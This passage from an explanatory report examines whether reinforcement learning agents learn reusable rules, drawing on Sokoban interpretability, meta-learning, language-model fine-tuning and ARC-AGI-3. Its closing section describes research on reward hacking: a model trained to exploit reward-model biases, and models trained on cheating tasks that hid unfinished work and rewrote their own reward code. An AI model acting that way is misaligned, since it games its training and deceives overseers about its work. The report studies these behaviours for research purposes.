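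They also compared these channels with probes as handles for changing the agent's next action. Editing the box channels produced the intended action in 86.3% of cases, against 82.5% for the box probe. For the agent's own path, the channels succeeded in 53.2% of cases and the probe in only 20.7%. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had given weight both to path channels and to channels that merely went along with them. A probe can thus predict the agent's moves well while much of what it reads has no effect on them. (The channels for the agent's path scored low because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included steps where it was.)

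### How a path grows from square to square

A path starts at both ends. Kernels that read the board raise the activation near boxes and targets, and then extension kernels lengthen the path at each update. For pushes to the right along a row, their effect is roughly

$$r_{\text{new}}(x) = r(x) + a\,r(x-1) + b\,r(x+1) - s(x)$$

where r(x) is the "box right" activation in column x, a and b are positive weights, and s(x) is a signal that stops the path at walls and targets. The real network multiplies several such sums together and limits their size.

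Suppose a box stands in column 2 and its target is in column 6. The network first activates column 2, because the box might go right from there, and column 5, because a push from there would put the box on the target. At the next update, the term with a extends the path forward from column 2 to column 3, and the term with b extends the path backward from column 5 to column 4. Columns 2 to 5 are now all marked for a push to the right. Without s(x), the target's column would be marked as well.

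The weight a reflects the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a transition model, a model of how actions change the world. Other kernels let a path turn, for example from "down" to "right". Their weights are smaller, so paths tend to continue straight where they can.

The same kernels can shorten a path. At a wall, the activation becomes negative, and the kernels carry the negative value back along the path until the path fades and an alternative can grow. When the researchers made the activation at one wall positive, the network laid its path straight through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, the same change stopped the path from shrinking in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones.

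If two paths compete for the same box, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger path remains active. Removing the connections between two such channels left both paths active. Taufeeque and colleagues call this mechanism "winner-takes-all".

### An extension kernel as a reusable rule

A forward extension kernel roughly implements the instruction "if the plan is to push a box right into this square, also plan to push it right from here, unless something blocks the way." It has a condition and a result, though the result is an entry in the plan rather than a move, much as some productions only set a subgoal. The winner-takes-all connections handle conflict resolution, so the network has the main parts of a rule set.

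The path channels represent the rule's condition, and the interventions show that they affect what the agent does, so the network meets two of the three conditions for applying a rule. Whether the rule also covers new cases is more complicated. On levels of the size it trained on, the network solves unfamiliar layouts. On larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on zigzag corridors. Training boards measured 10 × 10 with their outer walls, and the network solved zigzags up to 15 × 15 but none beyond, because the activations faded as the path grew longer. After the researchers multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, it solved zigzags up to 25 × 25. (The network's last layer fits only one board size, so they replaced it with a small probe that chose the action.)

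The rule therefore has a limited range, unlike a production, which either fires or does not and would not weaken after fifteen squares. Strengthening the rule's weights extends its range, which is good evidence that the researchers had found the right mechanism. However, larger multipliers could make the plan chaotic, and the network sometimes got stuck in a wrong path.

The kernel works the same way at every square because the designers chose a network that shares its weights across squares. Such a network cannot learn one extension rule for the left half of the board and another for the right, so this reuse is not evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find reusable rules. In a network without shared weights, the same behaviour might come from many separate links, like the bundle of 48 links for the position of the key in DoorKey.

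The four directions are a fairer test because "extend to the right" and "extend downwards" use different weights, and nothing in the design makes them similar. Training nevertheless produced similar extension patterns for all four directions, and Taufeeque and colleagues found them again in four other networks trained from different random weights. Each network thus learned much the same rule four times, rather than one rule that covered every direction. The four versions also differ somewhat. The main network has three channels for pushing boxes up and six for pushing them down, and when two routes are equally good, a stronger set of weights favours "down" over "right".

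The formula above is also simpler than the actual weights. The researchers averaged over many kernels to show the pattern, and most individual kernels contain a shifted version of it or include an extra square or two. No single block of weights is the rule in the way a line in a production system would be. By the definition used here, the network still applies the rule, though Hahn and Chater would probably disagree.

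### Planning as a rival to stored rules

An agent that plans can behave as if it had many rules that it does not store. Given time, the Sokoban agent avoids pushing a box into the entrance of a corridor it still needs. A surrogate fitted to its behaviour might contain the rule "do not block a corridor with a box in it", but the network may have no such rule and may work out the problem again in every level.

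Behaviour often cannot show whether an agent is following a rule or planning, as DoorKey illustrates. The rule "without the key, go to the key" gives the right action without considering the door. A planner would work out that getting the key, opening the door and reaching the goal leads to a reward, and would take the same first step. If there were two keys, one nearer to the agent and the other on its way to the door, a rule for fetching the nearest key would lead to a longer route than a plan would. But an agent that took the other key might still be following a slightly better rule, "take the key nearest the door".

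Bush and colleagues also studied thinking time by varying the length of the corridor in levels like those they used for steering. The agent solved at least half of the levels without standing still when the corridors were two squares long, but it had to stand still for three steps to do so when they were 14 squares long. Decoded plans show that the agent first planned to push the box onto the entrance. Meanwhile, its planned path to the far box grew backwards along the corridor, and the first plan changed only when this path reached the entrance, which took longer in longer corridors.

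The delay alone does not rule out a stored rule. Information in this network moves at most one square per convolution, apart from a shortcut that spreads a summary of the whole board. A rule about blocked corridors would also need information about the box at the far end, so it might take longer to apply in a long corridor. The decoded paths are better evidence against a stored rule, because applying one would not require building a route square by square. They would be stronger evidence if the researchers had counted how often the network builds routes this way instead of showing examples.

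Planning and rules can also overlap. The Sokoban network seems to build its plans by repeatedly applying general rules for constructing routes, such as "extend the path" and "withdraw from a wall". Its decision about a particular corridor results from applying these rules.

### Can a probe detect planning?

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026), a more recent study than the Sokoban experiments, relied on decoding. It trained a recurrent network (one with a memory) with PPO in ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 grid where the agent has to find food and water, avoid predators and remember where food grows back. Whenever the agent dies, it starts again in a new arena. It learned to explore in loops from its starting point and later to return to patches of food it had found.

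A decoder could predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from the network's memory. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this a strong indicator of planning. However, they describe no intervention on the memory, so, as with any probe, the result doesn't show that the agent uses the decoded information.

An agent's future position can be predictable even if the agent has no plan. In DoorKey, an agent that always walks to the bottom-right corner will be there in twenty steps, and a decoder trained on its activations would easily learn to predict this. The ForageWorld agent might likewise have a habit of returning to the last good patch. The researchers also trained it to track its own position, so its memory was bound to contain useful information about where it was. Their decoder was itself a recurrent network, which can compute more of the prediction itself than a linear probe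 can. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish planning from a simple heuristic, and suggest that planning may be a matter of degree.

A better test would be to edit the agent's memory so that the decoder reads a different destination, then see whether the agent goes there. If its route did not change, the decoder would have found information that predicts the agent's behaviour but that the agent does not use.

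### Planner or bundle of heuristics

Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence, which is close to this report's definition. The probes and the path channels are strong evidence that the Sokoban agent forms plans, and the interventions are strong evidence that plans influence its actions.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network first plans to push a box through a corridor, where it would get in the agent's way, and then switches to a longer route. They chose these examples, and the levels were hand-made. Taufeeque and colleagues later found a mechanism that explains part of this behaviour, in which negative activations at walls make the network give up a path that cannot work. But recognising that a box would run into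 a wall takes much less foresight than recognising that it would leave the agent no way to reach another box, and they do not explain this harder case in the same detail.

Some of the agent's choices look more like heuristics. The agent generally takes the shortest route, but it does not do so by comparing lengths, because no activation in the path channels represents the length of a route. Paths grow at a limited speed, so in ordinary play the shortest route usually connects first and then suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network compares lengths by starting it with two unfinished paths in its memory, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7. When both paths were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer path was three squares short and the other two, it chose the shorter one.

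The researchers also report behaviour they cannot explain. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, can change which plan it picks, with no benefit. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then returns to the first. This saves steps, but the researchers do not know how the agent decides when to switch.

The network builds routes with the same few operations for different boxes, layouts and, up to a point, board sizes, and changing those operations has the effects the researchers expected. "Bundle of heuristics" therefore does not fit this part of the network, though it may fit the part that chooses between routes and decides which box to move first. "Planner" is probably the right word for the whole agent, as long as it does not imply that the agent carefully compares every option.

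### How far the findings reach

The findings come mostly from one family of small networks in one game. Bush and colleagues also found the two concepts in DRCs with other numbers of layers and ticks, and they report evidence of planning in a different kind of network, one without memory, and in a small version of PAC-Man. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues say that other networks may learn a different algorithm. They have not fully explained the network they studied, in which 21 of the 96 channels have no label.

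Sokoban is also unusually convenient for this research. The player sees the whole board from above, the board stays still, and the network's memory has the same layout, so a researcher knows where to look for the network's plan for a given square. In DoorKey, the view moves and turns with the agent, so no fixed part of the input corresponds to a fixed place in the room. An agent that controls a robot through a list of joint angles has no grid. Bush and colleagues expect that researchers would then have to probe a whole layer at once, which requires larger probes that are more likely to learn patterns themselves instead of reading them from the network.

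The researcher also has to choose which concepts to test for. Bush and colleagues found that the network represents what the agent will do on each square, and rejected the alternative that it represents a list of future moves, because they had thought to test for both. If a network responds to whether a key lies on the floor, a probe for "has the key" will not reveal this unless someone thinks of that alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues avoided this problem by inspecting every channel of a network with 96 channels, but this becomes impractical for much larger networks.

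Poupart and colleagues propose applying methods from the study of language models to reinforcement learning agents. One is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Researchers don't have to name the features in advance, but they still have to work out what each one means. Another method is automated circuit discovery, which searches for the connections that matter for a particular behaviour. With either method, a proposed rule would still need to be tested by intervening on the network.

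## Reuse on new tasks

The Sokoban network builds paths in the same way on boards it has never seen, but all of those boards are still Sokoban. People carry rules further than that. Someone who has learnt to fetch a key for a door will also fetch one for a box, and someone who meets a strange lock will try things until they see how it works. These are different achievements:

| Reuse | Example in a key-and-door world | What the agent needs |
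|---|---|---|
| New layout | The key lies in a corner where it never lay in training | A condition that does not depend on the layout |
| Recombination | The key opens a box, and the box contains the key to the door | Rules that still work when their order or purpose changes |
| Rule discovery | One of three unfamiliar objects opens the door, and which one changes from episode to episode | A procedure for finding out which object works, and a memory of the result |

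The most common evidence is about new layouts, and it is mixed. It includes the DoorKey networks that kept their scores on larger grids and the agents that failed on altered Atari games. Recombination and rule discovery are closer to what people mean by understanding a skill.

### Sub-policies as building blocks

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999) introduced options, which became reinforcement learning's standard account of pieces of behavior that an agent can recombine. Each option has a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. In DoorKey, a "fetch the key" option could be available whenever the agent has no key, steer the agent to the key, and stop once the agent has it. A higher-level policy then chooses between options instead of between individual turns and steps.

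The value of choosing an option is the reward collected while it runs plus the value of the state where it ends. For an option o that starts in state s and runs for k steps,

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^{k} V(s_k)\right]$$

Reusing learned skills is attractive mainly because it makes a new task much easier to explore. A particular 20-step route through DoorKey is one of 5²⁰ possible sequences of the five actions, or about 95 trillion. An agent that already has the skills "fetch the key", "open the door" and "go to the green square", and picks among them at random, has a 1 in 27 chance of getting the order right in its first three choices. The first figure overstates the difficulty because many routes lead to the goal, but the difference is still very large.

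An option becomes the action part of a rule when the agent represents a general condition for choosing it and the option still works in places where it was not trained. The definition of an option guarantees neither. Its starting set only limits where the option can be used, so the condition that matters is whatever makes the higher-level policy choose it. The policy inside the option can be anything, even a table of actions for the cells of one layout, in which case "fetch the key" is the researcher's name for a stored route.

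Learned options often do not resemble anything a person would name. Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup (2017) showed how to train the options' policies and stopping points from reward alone. Their options may start in any state, so the starting set places no condition on when an option can be used. Unless something in training discourages this, methods like theirs tend to end up with options that stop after one step, or with a single option that runs the whole task, and either way the agent has nothing to recombine.

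Researchers can tell a network what the reusable parts are, but then the network has not discovered them itself. *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks* (2026) makes this point about an earlier network that controls a simulated arm with six muscles. At every moment, that network receives a label for the movement it should make, such as a straight reach or a clockwise arc. Its solution is made of reusable parts, but their organisation came from the labels. In the paper's own method, a network watches a demonstration, infers a control program from it, and then acts under that program. The network learns by reproducing a teacher's movements, so the method gives little evidence about whether reward would have produced the same parts.

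### Harlow's monkeys

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow published an early study of rule discovery in which eight rhesus monkeys worked through 344 problems. In each problem a monkey saw two objects, with food hidden under one of them. The food stayed with the same object on every trial, but the objects changed sides, so position did not predict where the food was. The first 32 problems lasted 50 trials each, the next 200 lasted six, and the last 112 averaged about nine.

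On the first few problems, the monkeys improved slowly and did little better than chance on the second trial. By the end, they still had to guess on the first trial, but they chose correctly on the second more than 90% of the time.

Every problem used a new pair of objects, so nothing a monkey had learnt about one pair could help with the next. The monkeys could still reuse a procedure, often called win-stay, lose-shift, which means choosing the same object again if it had food under it last time and otherwise choosing the other one. An animal that follows this perfectly is right on half of its first trials and all later ones, an average of 5.5 correct choices in six trials. Harlow called this kind of acquired ability a learning set. He argued that what looks like sudden insight in an experienced animal can result from long, gradual training on related problems.

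The procedure is a small set of rules whose condition, "my last choice was rewarded," applies to any pair of objects, such as a cup and a block. But it would fail if the food alternated between the two objects, because a monkey that followed it would be wrong on every trial after its first success.

### Networks that learn with fixed weights

Jane Wang and colleagues (2018) reproduced Harlow's pattern in a deep reinforcement learning agent. The agent's recurrent network received the current observation, the agent's previous action and the reward that followed. In their version of Harlow's task, the agent had to choose between two pictures on a screen, and each episode used a new pair.

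Standard reinforcement learning adjusted the weights over many episodes. Early in training, the agent's choices barely improved within an episode. Late in training, it chose at random on the first trial and almost always chose correctly from the second trial on.

The researchers then kept the weights fixed, and the agent still learned which picture was rewarded in each new problem. The learning within an episode must therefore take place in the activations, which have to hold both the last choice and its result. A slow learning process changes the weights over thousands of problems, and it produces a fast one that runs inside the network while the weights stay the same. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning.

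An experiment in a 2016 paper from much the same group, *Learning to reinforcement learn*, makes the learned procedure easier to see. In each episode the agent could pull levers five times. One of ten ordinary levers gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh lever gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the good lever, so that 0.3 meant the third. The eleventh lever never gives more than an ordinary lever on a single pull, but an agent that pulls it first and then uses the number collects 20.55 on average. An agent that tries the ordinary levers in turn until it finds the good one averages 11.

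The trained network pulled the eleventh lever first and then the lever that its payment indicated, although nobody had told the network that the payment was a code. The network's weights started out random and were trained only on reward, so this is unusually clear evidence that reinforcement learning alone can produce a procedure for finding things out.

The procedure is only as general as the family of tasks it was trained on. If 0.3 came to mean the seventh lever, the network would presumably still pull the third, because 0.3 always meant the third lever in training. The network discovers which lever yields reward in each new episode, but its method for discovering this is fixed in the weights, so the usual questions about memorising and shortcuts apply again to that method.

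### Agents trained on millions of tasks

Training on a wider range of tasks should make an agent less likely to learn a procedure that fits only one of them. DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team (2021) built XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates the terrain, objects and games. Each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, taking 200 billion steps in total. Its input included the goal of each game. The agents usually had some success on games held out of training, and the team described general behaviours such as moving objects around until the goal was met.

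A successor project from 2023, by DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team, comes closer to rule discovery. Its version of XLand has production rules that determine what happens when certain objects meet. For example, a black pyramid and a yellow sphere might vanish and leave a different object behind. Some of these rules are hidden from the player. An agent gets several attempts at the same task, so it can experiment early and use what it finds later. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, far too many to store. With its weights fixed, the agent improved across attempts at hand-designed tasks within minutes, a timescale similar to that of human players.

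These productions look like the ones in a model of human skill, but they state what will happen in the world, whereas "without the key, go to the key" states what to do. An agent has to combine a production it has discovered with a goal to choose an action. The XLand agents' scores show that they do this somehow. Probes and interventions like those used on Sokoban could test whether the agents' memory contains a separate record of the discovered production, and whether changing that record would change what they do next.

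### Language models when a rule changes

Researchers can also test rules with language models, because they can state a rule to the model in words. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Here the policy is the language model, and the action is a whole piece of text.

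Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules they could change. In one card game, the model has to use each of four cards once to write an arithmetic expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt always states which rule applies.

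Under the training rule, a king counts as 10, so the cards 2, 3, 4 and a king can make 24 as 10 + 4 × 3 + 2. Under the new rule, a king counts as 13, so the same combination makes 27 and the model has to find another, such as 13 + 4 × 2 + 3. A model that has learnt "a king is 10" will fail here even if its arithmetic is perfect.

Their other task is navigation through city streets by written directions. Training uses compass directions ("northeast"), and the test uses relative ones ("slightly right"). Each task has a version in text and a version with images. Chu and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.2-Vision, with PPO as the reinforcement learning method. These are the scores under the rules that the model had not trained on, in per cent:

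| Task | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

(The card scores count solved deals, and the navigation scores count correct single steps.)

The gap between the methods is large and in the same direction in all four rows, but most of it comes from the damage done by supervised fine-tuning. The starting model already chose the right relative direction four times in five. Fine-tuning on compass directions nearly destroyed that ability, while reinforcement learning improved it. On the cards, reinforcement learning added about three points, and the model still failed about 85% of deals under the new rule. The paper's description of this result as "learns generalisable rules" is generous.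 It would be safer to say that reinforcement learning does not overwrite the ability to follow a stated rule.

The prompt states the new card values, so the model doesn't have to discover them. The test resembles one criterion for human rule use, in which people receive an abstract rule and then apply it to particular problems. Two features of the set-up make it hard to credit reward alone for the result. Reinforcement learning started from a model that had already received some supervised fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues found useful for keeping its answers in a stable format. The model could also try again after the checker's reply, with the earlier attempts and replies still in view. Allowing more attempts improved performance on the changed rules, so part of what carried over may be skill at using feedback.

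*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a later paper, attributes much of the gap to the data. It accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better in such comparisons, but proposes that supervised fine-tuning can close the gap with filtered training examples. It also cites work in which small models that learned from a larger model's answers outperformed models trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning. If the data does explain much of the gap, "memorises" and "generalises" describe combinations of method and data, not fixed properties of either method.

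### Learning rules without reward

Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Internalized Experience* that supervised training can produce reusable rules. They trained small language models on records of actions and their results, without any reward. In one of their worlds, Blocksworld, a gripper stacks and unstacks blocks. The rules concern when an action is possible and what it changes. The models then had to apply them to blocks and arrangements that were not in the training records.

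In artificial worlds with a fixed set of rules, a model trained for a fixed number of steps correctly answered 39.0% of questions about possible actions when it had 50 different source examples, and 61.8% when it had 1,600. CoinRun agents had likewise earned more reward when trained on more levels.

Long and colleagues found that training models on more rules made their predictions worse. They asked models to predict the next state in the same 200 cases, all involving the same five types of action. Models trained on only those five types got 98.7% right, while models trained on 20 types got 47.7%, although the rules for the five had not changed. With a fixed training budget, each type probably received fewer examples, which may explain much of the drop. Even so, learning some rules came at the expense of others, which would not happen in a program that stored each rule separately.

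Their most revealing result came from varying the number of actions in a sequence. Some models trained to predict the final state only after 16 actions, while others trained on a mixture of 1, 4, 8 and 16. When tested on 16 actions, the two groups scored within 0.3 points of each other, but on a single action the models trained only on 16 were 59.4 points behind. Unlike a person who can work out the effect of sixteen moves, these models could not apply the same rule to one move, so what they had learnt was at least partly tied to the length of the sequence. Either they did not compute the result move by move, or they could do so only when the question had a familiar form.

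Long and colleagues call success on held-out cases "behavioral evidence of rule reuse", which is as much as their results support. The network handles new cases within a range, as it must if it has learned a rule, but the results leave open what it represents. Their work shows that a network can learn reusable rules without the reward used in reinforcement learning.

### Games without instructions

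ARC-AGI-3 tests how well current language models discover rules. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026 as a set of turn-based games that an agent must explore (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). At each step, the agent receives a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. It gets no list of objects, no rules and no goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). The Decoder reported at the launch that people with no prior knowledge of the games solved all 135.

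The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with a human baseline. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. Scores on the partly hidden set of games have risen very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | best at launch | about 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
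| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The first two rows come from Zeng and colleagues, and the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026*, a news site's report (Faisal, 2026) on results that ARC Prize released on 4 December, so they are less certain than the rest.

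If the games in ARC Prize's (2026) hold-out set stayed hidden, as intended, memorising particular games cannot explain these scores. Blind search also fits poorly, because a program that tried actions until something worked would have needed far more actions than Astra did. With the provider's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

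According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote down game mechanics in its notes as logical rules, using a shorthand it invented. One note records the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. A production system for DoorKey would keep these facts in its declarative memory. Another note lists, in order, the lengths to which certain mechanisms should be extended or shortened. In a separate set-up where Astra could run code, it wrote programs for the rules of a maze with guards and added to them as it encountered combat and patrols. It used one program to compare its predictions with what happened.

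As far as behaviour can show, Astra therefore infers unstated rules and acts on them. Its notes allow an easy test of the stronger claim that a represented rule produces the action. A researcher could change "carrying nothing" to "carrying a block", leave the screen unchanged, and see whether Astra's next moves follow the edited note. With the standard harness they often should, because Astra's earlier findings in a game reach its later moves mainly through its notes. ARC Prize's report describes the notes but no such edit.

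None of this shows that reinforcement learning produced the ability. A model like Astra first learns from a vast amount of text, including program code, descriptions of games and accounts of how people test ideas, and its later training mixes several methods. ARC Prize tested only the finished model. To credit reinforcement learning, one would need to take copies of the model that differ only in whether they had that stage and test them on the same games. Chu and colleagues made this kind of comparison on much smaller tasks. Wang's lever-pulling network is better evidence on this point, even though its task is trivial by comparison, because it began with random weights and learned only from reward.

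Some of the improvement also comes from the harness, the software that runs the model. Astra's best score rose by 37 points when the same weights ran with better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 from keeping its reasoning and condensing its history. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the record of play, and plan with it. They report about 99% on the public games, a figure that ARC Prize has not verified. In such a system the rules exist as text outside the network, so anyone can read, test and edit them. The system applies rules in the plainest sense, but it does so through the model and its software together.

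ARC-AGI-3 is also a good setting for finding rules. Its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, as ARC Prize points out, so trying an action once is often enough to establish what it does. A single trial could be misleading in a game with sticky actions.

### Rules about where reward comes from

In Harlow's task and its descendants, a learner finds out what is rewarded in each new problem. An agent could apply the same kind of rule to its own training by finding out what the source of reward favours and doing that. In ordinary training, this rule and the intended one lead to the same behaviour as long as the source rewards what the designers want.

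The reward often comes from another neural network. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train a language model. A reward model has errors, so it may give answers high scores for irrelevant reasons. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built a language model to exploit such errors. They listed 52 supposed biases, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. They first trained the model on synthetic documents that describe the biases, then trained it to exploit some of them and held out the rest.

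The finished model also exploited biases from the held-out part. Training had never encouraged these behaviours, so separate habits such as "add chocolate to recipes" cannot explain them. A more general rule can explain them, which is to do whatever the model believes reward models rate highly. The model recombines what it has learned by applying a rule learned from some cases to beliefs it acquired from the documents.

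The result is limited evidence about reinforcement learning because the model learned about the held-out biases by predicting the next word in documents, not by trying answers and receiving rewards. An agent that had to find the biases by trial and error would face a much harder problem. Training on the documents alone might also have produced the behavior, since a model trained on extensive text about AI systems adding chocolate may start to do it. The important comparison is therefore with a copy that was trained on the documents but never trained to exploit any bias.

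In an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues did use reinforcement learning to instil this sort of behaviour. They trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, beginning with flattery and ending with altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the models a new task in which they could edit the code that computed their reward. One of the trained models rewrote this code in 45 of 32,768 attempts (about 0.14%), and a model without this training never did. If the trained model has a rule such as "go for the reward at its source", the rule very rarely overrides whatever else governs its behaviour. So few cases could also come from many weak tendencies that occasionally add up.

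Moving the green square in DoorKey distinguished between two rules, and a similar change would work for the model that adds chocolate. The researcher could give it convincing new information that reward models have been corrected and now penalize such recipes. The model should then leave the chocolate out if it acts on its beliefs about what reward models reward, but keep adding it if it has a collection of trained habits, at least for the biases it was trained to exploit.
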